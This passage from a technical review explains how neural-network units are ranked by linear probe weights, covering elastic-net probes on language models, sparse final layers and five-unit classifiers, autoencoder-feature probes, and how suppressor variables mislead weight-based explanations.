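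NeuroX, the software toolkit that implements the method, ranks units by their raw absolute weights and doesn't multiply those weights by any measure of activation. According to its documentation, units added in the same step are in arbitrary order, so if one step adds 40 units, the difference between 1st and 40th place means nothing. The default step is 1%, and smaller steps give a finer ranking.

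The toolkit also takes the square root of the sum in the squared penalty, which the published formula does not. According to the documentation, this makes no difference to the result, given the scaling factor. The two forms can lead to the same weights, but generally with different values of λ₂, so a value copied from the paper may not have the same strength in the code.

### How strong should the penalties be?

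Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of penalty strengths on English part-of-speech tags. These are the accuracies with only one penalty in use:

| Strength | Absolute penalty only | Squared penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% |
| 0.00001 | 93.41% | 94.01% |
| 0.0001 | 90.87% | 93.99% |
| 0.001 | 82.80% | 93.71% |
| 0.01 | 47.73% | 91.28% |
| 0.1 | 14.30% | 80.51% |

The absolute penalty lowers accuracy far more at the same strength. At 0.1 the probe probably no longer uses the activations and gives every word the most common tag, since many of the strongest settings in the grid give exactly 14.30% accuracy.

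Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 0.00001, which gives 93.40% accuracy, and used these values in all their experiments. At that strength, adding the squared penalty to the absolute one changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The squared penalty was included to keep groups of correlated units together, and it may be too weak to do that, but accuracy alone can't show whether it changed the ranking.

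Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the manual choice with a score:

score = 0.5 × (accuracy with top units − accuracy with bottom units) − 0.5 × (accuracy without penalties − accuracy with them)

The top and bottom units are the first and last 20% of the ranking, and the probe's other inputs are set to zero. The score is higher for penalties that separate useful units from useless ones with little loss of accuracy. Because the search selects penalties that produce a large gap between top and bottom units, such a gap is weaker evidence for the ranking.

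### Does the probe know more than a dictionary?

Ranking units is worthwhile only if the probe has found useful information in their activations. Dalvi and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, regardless of the sentence.

| Task | Baseline | Translation network | Next-word network |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
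| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| German part of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| French part of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.1% |

For English parts of speech, the translation network's probe beats the baseline by 1.9 points. The paper's text mentions one case where a probe does worse than the baseline, but its table shows two, both in French. These small margins matter for the ranking because a probe could get most of its accuracy by recognising individual words, in which case its top units might respond to words like "January" or "nothing" rather than to anything more general about grammar. The translation network's semantic probe beats the baseline by a clearer margin of 5.9 points.

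Durrani and colleagues tested for this kind of memorisation with a control task, in which each word gets a random tag that it keeps throughout the text. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising words. With all 9,984 units of BERT, a 2018 language network, the part-of-speech probe was 14.5 points more accurate on the real tags than on the random ones. With only the 400 top-ranked units, the gap was 31.7 points, while accuracy on the real tags hardly changed. So the top units support more than memorisation, or at least a probe restricted to them can memorise less.

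Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the top-ranked units make up 25% of each tag's total absolute weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives need several dozen, the full stop fewer than ten, and months of the year a couple. The top unit for months responds most to "August", "July" and "January", but its ten strongest words also include "presidential". Dalvi and colleagues then tested the ranking by keeping some units and zeroing the probe's other inputs. The probe did much better with the top-ranked units than with the bottom-ranked ones.

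### Which layers do the top units come from?

A ranking over an all-unit classifier also shows which layers the top units come from. The joined vector has no layer labels, but *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives a rule for recovering them, which is to divide the column number by the number of units per layer. The whole part of the result is the layer, and the remainder is the unit. BERT has 768 units in each of 13 layers, counting the embedding layer, which represents the words before any further processing. If columns, layers and units are all numbered from zero, column 5,000 is unit 392 of layer 6. Because the layers are equally wide, an even spread of 400 top units would put about 31 in each.

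Durrani and colleagues trained such classifiers on four language networks: BERT, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo, a version of ELMo built from transformer layers. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (splitting a sentence into phrases) and CCG supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,272 tags describing how it combines with its neighbours. For each task, they looked for the smallest number of top-ranked units that let a retrained classifier come within about half a point of its accuracy with all units.

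| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

For parts of speech, most of the top units in XLNet and T-ELMo come from the lower layers, while those in BERT and ELMo come from every layer. For semantic tags, the first layer after the embeddings supplies the most units in every network except BERT, where layers 4 to 7 do. For the syntactic tasks, the top units come from higher layers. In BERT, chunking relies mostly on the middle and higher layers and supertagging on the final ones, though BERT's top units are still spread more widely across layers than those of the other networks.

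The units for an individual tag can be in different layers from those for the task as a whole. The units for foreign words are mostly in the final layers of all four networks, whereas those for adjectives are in layer 0 or 1.

Durrani and colleagues argue that one joint probe shows the differences between layers more clearly than separate probes for each layer. Earlier work with separate probes on T-ELMo found that layer 1 was best for parts of speech, but layers 2 and 3 were almost as good. In the joint ranking, layer 1 clearly dominates.

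The method may partly account for the sharper picture. If three layers contain nearly the same information, an absolute penalty favours the layer with a slight advantage and drops much of the rest, so a small difference in information can become a large difference in unit counts. The penalty also works against layers with small activations, which might be why XLNet's embedding layer supplies very few top units in any task. Another possible reason is that later layers already contain its information.

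### What fine-tuning does to the ranking

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) repeated the ranking after fine-tuning BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a particular task. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the top units for grammar shifted from higher to lower layers. The shift was especially large for RoBERTa after training on sentiment and for XLNet after training to judge whether a sentence answers a question. BERT's top units stayed in the same layers.

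The probes on separate layers suggest that the higher layers lost grammatical information, not that it moved down through the network. In the higher layers, part-of-speech and chunking accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet in the worst cases. The lower layers did not improve, and even the best layer stayed slightly below its original accuracy. Since the number of top units is fixed, the lower layers' share of them must rise when units from the higher layers drop out.

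The same study compared probes using the top-ranked and bottom-ranked 5% of units, about 500 each. These are some of the part-of-speech results:

| Network | Fine-tuned on | Top 5% | Bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | nothing | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| BERT | sentiment | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| RoBERTa | nothing | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa | sentiment | 95.6% | 60.4% |
| XLNet | nothing | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| XLNet | question answering | 94.7% | 10.3% |

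Before fine-tuning, the bottom units are nearly as good as the top ones. A low rank therefore doesn't show that a unit lacks information about the class, because the joint probe may have used the same information from other units. After fine-tuning, the rank is much more informative in RoBERTa and XLNet, where the bottom units have lost most of their information about the class.

### Rankings in recent language models

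Researchers still rank units by probe weight in current language models, though many now use only the absolute-value (L1) penalty, which sets most weights to zero and leaves a short ranked list. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched all the layers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo models together for units that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. About ten selected units separated them well, but random sets of the same size also did better than one might expect.

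Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for units that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Their probe's input for each unit is the size of what the unit adds to its layer's output divided by the size of the whole output, rather than the raw activation. This puts units with very different activations on a more comparable scale. It also makes every input positive or zero, so a positive weight means that the more the unit adds, the more likely the probe is to predict a hallucination. They keep the units with positive weights and call them H-Neurons, although one passage describes H-Neurons as all the units with nonzero weights.

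*Rewriting or Reweighting?* also selects units with positive weights for repetition and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. This rule excludes units whose activity counts against the behaviour, even if their weights are the largest in the table by absolute value.

Some probes have no obvious top units. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemma 2, found that the weights on ordinary hidden dimensions cluster near zero without large outliers. They can still be sorted, but small differences then decide which units come first. The study got a few clearly larger weights by first passing the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses them as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The probe on these features was less accurate, and its top entries are autoencoder features rather than units of the original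 network.

### Do the rankings agree?

A unit can also be judged on its own, without a classifier trained on all units together. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared the units chosen by an absolute-penalty probe with the units that individually separate human from machine-written text. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in at least one) was only 0.05 to 0.19.

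The paper concludes that the two rules select largely different units, but the sizes of the sets make this hard to judge. For four of the text generators, the individual rule selected 4 to 13 times as many units as the probe. Even if it had included every unit the probe selected, the overlap would have been only about 0.08 to 0.25. The result for GPT-2's text is more informative because the two sets are about the same size. Their overlap of at most 0.19 means they share no more than about a third of their units.

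We should expect some disagreement between rankings, since a joint probe needs only one of several units that carry the same information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a re-test of H-Neurons, found such duplicates for 19 of 22 selected units in Gemma 3 4B. In that model, even the rankings from sparse and dense probes overlapped only weakly.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six rules on three language networks and found more agreement. Three of the rules use the absolute weights of a linear probe, with the absolute penalty, the squared penalty or both. Another, called Probeless, takes a unit's mean activation on words of the class and subtracts its mean on all other words. The best rules shared more than 60% of their top units. For parts of speech in BERT, these were the average overlaps with the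 other rules:

| Rule | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.240 |
| Squared penalty | 0.177 |
| Random choice | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of quality because retraining a classifier on the chosen units is a poor test. Even with randomly chosen units, a new classifier reached 81% on parts of speech using 30 units and 92% using 100. The test also favours rankings that come from a similar classifier.

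Their alternative has a related weakness. Three of the six rules are the same linear classifier with different penalties, so they are likely to agree. But Probeless, which trains no classifier, had the highest overlap, so the agreement can't come only from this similarity.

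## What is gained by forcing most of the weights to zero?

Even after sorting a class's weights by size, a reader has to stop somewhere in the list, and the weights below that point still affect the classifier's answers. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each of the thousand ImageNet classes. Suppose that for some class ten units have a weight of 1, the other 2,038 have a weight of 0.02, and every activation is 1. The top ten units add 10 to the logit and the rest add about 41. Someone who read only the top ten would miss four fifths of the logit, even though each of the other weights is too small to be worth reading by itself.

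Training the classifier so that most of its weights are exactly zero may leave each class with few enough nonzero weights to read them all.

### How a penalty produces zeros

The elastic net's zeros come from its absolute penalty, which pulls a weight of 0.01 towards zero as hard as a weight of 1. The squared penalty's pull shrinks in proportion to the weight, so it does not produce zeros. Under an absolute penalty of strength λ, a weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the classification loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

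Some training methods apply these pulls directly. After each gradient step, they move every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and then divide it by a constant for the squared penalty. Here is what each operation does to dog's row in the toy table:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Absolute penalty (move by 0.3) | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
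| Squared penalty (divide by 2) | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

A zero weight in a softmax classifier, like any other weight, is relative to the other classes, so it doesn't mean the unit is irrelevant to the class.

### Refitting only the last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the last layers of ResNet-50 and BERT with sparse ones and left all the earlier layers unchanged. Their procedure has four steps:

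1. Record the activations that feed the last layer, and rescale each unit's to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the weakest elastic-net penalty at which every weight is zero.
3. Lower the penalty in about 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, refitting the classifier each time.
4. Choose the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best.

The resulting series of classifiers is called a regularisation path. Units enter it one after another as the penalty falls, so they can also be ranked by their order of entry.

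Wong and colleagues had to write new software for this because the standard program took nearly 13 hours to compute a path for 50,000 small images. Theirs took 33 minutes for the same images and about six hours for all of ImageNet.

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy. Classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten. Of the twelve sparse toxicity classifiers in Wong and colleagues' detailed results, only the one for insults improved on the dense layer (the ordinary kind, with few or no zero weights), although they describe the sparse toxicity classifiers as an improvement.

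### Do the top units account for the predictions?

To find out how much a reader would miss by looking only at the largest weights, Wong and colleagues kept the k largest weights of each class and set the rest to zero. They also did the reverse, setting the k largest to zero and keeping the rest. In the table, "robust" marks a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images, and SST is a set of sentences from film reviews. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet, 10% on Places-10 and 50% on the text tasks.

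| Task | k | Dense: all | Dense: top k | Dense: others | Sparse: all | Sparse: top k | Sparse: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, robust | 10 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| SST | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
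| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Severely toxic comments | 5 | 71.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the dense SST classifier, the top five units alone give little better than chance accuracy, and the classifier does almost as well without them. Reading only the top of the ranking can therefore be misleading. On Places-10, the top units alone do nearly as well as all the units together, and so do the remaining units alone.

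In the sparse layers, the top units usually come close to the full accuracy. This is partly because keeping the ten largest weights changes nothing if a class has only ten nonzero weights, which probably explains the identical figures for Places-10. ImageNet is a better test because the typical class loses at least half its nonzero weights, and accuracy there falls by only 2.4 points.

Sparse layers can also fail the test. In three of the twelve toxicity classifiers, including the one for severely toxic comments, the top five units gave exactly 50% accuracy. Even with most weights set to zero, these classifiers needed more than five units.

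### Can people use the shorter lists?

Wong and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict what a network would do. Each task showed three photographs and five patterns, synthetic images that each strongly activate one unit, along with the units' weights. Without knowing the class, the worker had to choose the photograph that best matched the patterns. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability of the class.

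The study used the robust ResNet-50, with a sparse layer averaging 39 units per class. It covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each kind of layer and five workers per task.

| | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Correct photograph shows the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The last row is the most impressive because the workers often predicted the network's preference even when none of the best-scoring objects belonged to the class.

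However, the five patterns were drawn at random from all the units whose weight was more than 5% of the class's largest. That leaves a few dozen units at most in the sparse layer but could leave many hundreds in the dense one, so five units are a much smaller sample of a dense row. The study shows that people can't understand a dense row from a random handful of its units, but not how they would do with the five largest weights.

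A second study looked at units that two classes share. Workers saw three photographs from each class that strongly activated the unit, and judged whether all six had a visible pattern in common. They found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. They also judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to belong to the object's surroundings rather than the object itself.

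In the third study, setting a single unit to zero corrected 26% of the images that the robust network with a sparse layer had misclassified. Workers said that this unit's pattern was present in the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen unit, so a person can see the cause of many of these mistakes.

A sparse layer is a new classifier, so what people learn from it may not be true of the original. Wong and colleagues checked this for a version of BERT that other researchers had trained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer's units suggested that such words now counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the sparse classifier's answer to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time, and the original dense classifier's answer 62.2% of the time. The original network therefore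 had the same fault, but it was hard to see in the dense row.

### Selecting units from every layer

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, had earlier used an absolute-value limit to select units from all the layers of a trained network except those closest to the output. They reduced each channel's grid of values to one number by squaring the values, summing them and taking the square root. They then divided each number by its layer's total and joined the layers into one vector.

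For each class, they looked for the weights w that minimise

(sum over images of (w·x − label)²), subject to (sum of absolute weights) ≤ μ

Here x is the joined vector for an image, and the label is 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. Limiting the total absolute weight has the same effect as penalizing it, and a lower limit μ generally leaves fewer nonzero weights.

This method fits each class separately instead of using softmax, so the weights are easier to interpret because they have no arbitrary part shared by all classes. Adding the same vector to every class's row would change the predictions and usually make them worse.

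Dividing by the layer's total also makes the numbers smaller in wider layers. The average is 1/64 in a layer with 64 channels and 1/4,000 in one with 4,000 units. A unit in the wider layer therefore needs a weight about 60 times as large to have the same typical effect, which uses up more of the limit. Even so, most of the units that Oramas and colleagues selected for ImageNet came from the fully connected layers near the output, which are usually wide.

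Setting μ to 10 selected between 46 and 248 units for each of four datasets: handwritten digits, ImageNet, a set of cat species and breeds, and photographs of people in twelve cities. Some of the units for the digit 2 responded to empty space, which apparently helped rule out a 0.

To test the selection, Oramas and colleagues set the selected units to zero in the original network. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random units from the same layers, so they had selected units that the network uses. It also fell further than when they removed units selected from the convolutional layers alone. But they removed the units for all classes together, so the experiment can't show that the units selected for Siamese cats matter more for Siamese cats than for other breeds.

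They also made artificial pictures of a flower in which only the colour of certain parts determined the class, so they knew which region a heatmap should highlight. Heatmaps of the selected units matched that region better than heatmaps from existing methods did. This supports the selection, although part of the improvement may come from how they drew the heatmaps.

### Classifiers with five units per class

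A list of 20 or 30 units is still hard for a person to keep in mind. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) aimed for an average of five units per class, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Their SLDD-Model also draws the units for all classes from a single pool of 50.

The pool is small so that classes have to share units. If each of 200 bird species had five units of its own, those units might just detect the species, and listing them would not explain how the classifier recognizes it. With 50 units and five per species, each unit serves 20 species on average and is more likely to detect a general feature, such as the shape of a bill.

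Norrenbrock and colleagues train an ordinary network with an added loss term that encourages units to respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 units, compute a regularisation path with Wong and colleagues' software and choose a classifier with about five nonzero weights per class. Finally, they fix these weights and continue training the rest of the network.

The last step, further training, has a large effect. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the original accuracy was 76.1%. With five units per class from the full 2,048, it fell to 62.2%, and further training raised it to 76.7%. With the pool of 50, accuracy was 44.8% before this training and 72.8% after. The training changes the units to suit the short lists, so the lists describe the new network, and we can't use them to learn which five units the original one relied on.

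A successor, *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), also simplifies the sizes of the weights. It keeps the largest weights, five per class on average, and replaces each with a positive or negative number of the same size, so a unit counts for a class, against it or not at all. The method alternates this step with further training of the network.

The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two sets of bird photographs. In TravelingBirds, the background matches the species during training but not during testing, so a network that relies on backgrounds does badly.

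| Classifier | Birds (CUB-2011) | TravelingBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense last layer | 86.7% | 39.4% | 76.1% |
| Last layer refitted, at most 5 units per class | 77.7% | 36.0% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

Q-SENN loses 0.8 points on ordinary bird photographs and gains almost 28 on TravelingBirds. Refitting only the last layer made the result slightly worse, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain. The shared units, the extra training and the term that encourages variety could each have contributed.

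Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, simplified the table further. Every class has exactly five units with a weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and there are no biases. A logit is just the sum of five activations. To choose the units, an optimisation program looks for the assignment with the highest total of

(correlation of each class with its units) − (similarity between the selected units) + (bonus for units that respond to a small part of the image)

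No two classes may have the same five units. As before, the rest of the network then trains with the assignment fixed.

These rows are easy to compare because any unit that two classes share cancels out of the difference between their logits. In the paper's example, Rottweiler and Doberman share all their units except those for the head, so the network distinguishes the two breeds by the head alone. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than earlier compact, interpretable classifiers, including on ImageNet. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the method to visual foundation models, which are large image networks trained for general use.

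### Sparse probes on autoencoder features

Researchers studying language models have tried to get a more readable list by training the probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. If a class depends on only a few concepts, a sparse probe on these features might also need less training data and be more accurate.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them with an absolute penalty. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression with a squared penalty.

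Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the autoencoder probes included. They then compared the two choices on test data. Comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with one ordinary probe would have favoured the autoencoders, because the best of many probes can score well by luck.

Including the autoencoder probes didn't help. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Including them also didn't improve overall performance when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with logistic regression, the autoencoder probes did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

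One of these failures is easy to understand because the feature is readable. To detect the phrase "living room", the probe relied on a feature that scored 0.99 in English, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The features also helped find faults in the data. A feature that separated human from AI-written text with a score of 0.82 responded mostly to full stops, and the AI texts in this dataset were more likely to end with one. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same fault with an ordinary probe by looking at which words activated it most.

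A short list of features isn't necessarily a correct explanation, either. The best feature for recognising places in Italy scored 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Kantamneni and colleagues mention another study in which autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related tasks, but the ordinary probes there used only a single token (a word or part of a word). In their own experiments, autoencoder probes that used every token in a text beat single-token ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, but on only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

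### What can a short list leave out or wrongly include?

A unit can be missing from the list even though it carries the same information as one that is present. Suppose the network had an exact copy of u3. The classifier could keep dog's weight of 1.5 on u3 or divide it equally between the two units. The predictions would be the same either way, and so would the absolute penalty, since 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Dividing the weight would reduce the squared penalty from 2.25 to 1.125, so minimising that penalty would divide the weight.

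These omissions affect how we should interpret the top-k test. In the sparse layers, accuracy was often close to chance without the top units, and Wong and colleagues conclude that those units are necessary. They are necessary for the sparse classifier because it gives the other units little or no weight. But the dense SST classifier reached 91.3% accuracy without its own top five units, so other units in the same activations clearly carried information about sentiment.

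The squared penalty can keep correlated units together only if it is strong enough, but a stronger penalty would also make the lists longer. In their speed tests, Wong and colleagues used a setting of 0.99, where 1 would mean no squared penalty. *QPM* instead avoids selecting similar units, which makes the list more varied but less complete.

The missing copies don't affect the decisions of a classifier that uses the sparse layer, because the list includes every unit that directly affects the logit. But the list is seriously incomplete for someone who wants to know where a network represents dogs.

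The list can also contain suppressors, which carry no information about the class but help cancel noise in another unit. An absolute penalty delays suppressors but doesn't exclude them, since they reduce the loss like any other useful input. The first unit on the path must be correlated with a class, and a suppressor can enter only after the unit whose noise it cancels.

The delay may be short. Suppose one unit is the sum of a class signal and an equal amount of unrelated noise, and a second unit, the suppressor, contains only that noise. With rescaled inputs and a squared-error loss, the suppressor enters when the penalty has fallen to about 41% of the value at which the first unit entered. Wong and colleagues' path continues down to 0.1% of that value, so their final list could easily include a suppressor.

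*QPM* is less likely to select a suppressor because it scores each unit by the unit's own correlation with the class, which would be zero for a pure suppressor. But the network keeps training after selection, and the fixed weights don't guarantee that each unit will still be correlated with all of its classes. Checking this would require measuring the correlations again in the finished network.

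## Can a unit with a large weight carry no information about the class?

Yes, suppressors can appear in a sparse list of units and can also have some of the largest weights in a class's row. Haufe and colleagues (2014) showed this with a two-input example in their work on interpreting linear models of brain recordings.

### A unit that only cancels noise

Suppose that u1 responds to dogs but also to bright light, while u2 responds only to bright light. Let s be the dog signal, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for other pictures. Let d be the brightness of the picture relative to the average, which has nothing to do with whether it shows a dog. Then

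u1 = s + d

u2 = d

Here are six pictures:

| Picture | s | d | u1 | u2 | u1 − u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dark | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Dog, average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, bright | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Truck, dark | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Truck, average | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Truck, bright | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Nobody could pick out the dogs from u2 alone, since it takes the same values for dogs and trucks. u1 is more useful, but it equals 1 for both the average dog and the bright truck. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly in all six cases. (With two softmax classes, these weights are the difference between the two rows.)

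The two units are tied when ranked by absolute weight. Multiplying each weight by its unit's standard deviation barely separates them. If s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4, the results are 2.24 for u1 and 2 for u2. The suppressor can even outrank the informative input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large.

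u2 carries no information about the class only when taken by itself. If we already know that u1 is 1, then a u2 of 0 means a dog and a u2 of 2 means a truck. The classifier is therefore right to use it, and the mistake would be to conclude that dogs make u2 less active.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of this mistake. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good classifier would use the patient's sex to correct for that difference. A doctor who saw a large weight on sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

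### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to calculate how each unit varies with the classifier's output. With the variances above, u1 has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, u2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4 because they share d. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights gives the activation pattern:

((5, 4), (4, 4)) × (1, −1) = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

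The suppressor's value is now zero. Computing each unit's covariance with the output directly gives the same numbers and is much easier for a large table. For the VGG11 version of NeuroView, this takes 2,752 covariances per class instead of a matrix with 7.6 million entries.

The weight of −1 on u2 correctly describes what the classifier computes. If u2 rose by 1 and u1 stayed the same, the output would fall by 1. Setting u2 to zero would also make the classifier wrong about two of the six pictures. The pattern shows something different, which is which units carry the signal that the classifier extracts.

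The difference between the weights and the pattern also matters when adding "dog" to a network's activations. In this example, turning a truck into a dog at the same brightness raises u1 and leaves u2 unchanged. This change follows the pattern. Moving the activations along the weights would also lower u2, as if the picture had become darker.

With more than two classes, the calculation needs some care. Adding the same vector to every row of a softmax table changes every class's pattern by the same amount, so the patterns should come from centred weights or from the difference between two rows. Logits can also rise and fall together, as those for dog and cat might. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the full formula for this case:

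patterns = (covariance of the units) × (weights) × (inverse covariance of the outputs)

The last factor, an inverse, separates what is specific to each output. It exists only if one class is left out, because centred logits always have the same sum.

### When does the pattern mislead?

The calculation recovers the signal exactly if the activations mix signal and noise linearly and the classifier's output contains no noise. Gjølbye and colleagues note that linear discriminant analysis without a penalty removes suppressors from the pattern completely.

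A penalty on the weights can give a suppressor a nonzero value in the pattern. If the penalty shrinks the weight on u2 to −0.5 and leaves u1's at 1, the output becomes s + 0.5d, and the pattern becomes (5 − 2, 4 − 2) = (3, 2). The suppressor now has two thirds of u1's value because the output depends partly on brightness. Most probes that researchers use to rank units have such a penalty, so their patterns may still contain suppressors.

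Using the true classes instead of the classifier's output would give (1, 0) again, whatever the weights. Gjølbye and colleagues reject this option because the result would describe the data and not the classifier. Probeless does use the true classes, ranking units by a difference in mean activation. For a single class, this difference is proportional to the covariance between the unit's activation and the class label, so Probeless effectively computes an activation pattern without a classifier.

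Patterns can also give high values to units that the classifier doesn't use. If a third unit were an exact copy of s and had a weight of zero, its pattern would be 1, the same as u1's. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the inputs that are related to the class and also score as important under a conventional method. In this example, only u1 would remain.

A high value in the pattern doesn't show that a unit responds to the object, either. If photographs of one class tend to have a watermark, a unit that detects the watermark is related to the class and will have a high value. Unlike a suppressor, it helps predict the class in these photographs, but it will fail on photographs without the watermark.

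Larger activations give a unit a larger covariance, and so a larger pattern value, but a smaller weight. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives a correlation, which doesn't depend on the unit's scale but falls when the unit is noisy.

### Tests with a known answer

To compare explanation methods, Wilming and colleagues made 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A strong distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners, and all pixels also had correlated noise. The right half of the image therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

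They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and tested whether each method ranked the pixels related to the class above the others. A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost always right, the results were roughly as follows:

- Activation patterns approached a perfect score.
- SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, did moderately well.
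- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one image, levelled off at about 0.6.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values between images and measures the increase in errors, also levelled off at about 0.6.

The raw weights in the upper right corner were substantial. Permutation importance was much higher there than in the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor.

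The patterns' success is unsurprising because the images came from the same kind of linear mixture that the pattern calculation assumes. The failures are more informative because they occurred on simple data with accurate classifiers. The experiment can't show how common suppressors are among the units of real networks, and Wilming and colleagues say the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate.

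The 2023 theoretical study derives formulas for many of these methods on a problem with two inputs, one of them a suppressor. The weights, LIME, permutation importance and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The activation pattern and a few other methods give it exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data as well as the model. This can't be the whole explanation, because by their formulas a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

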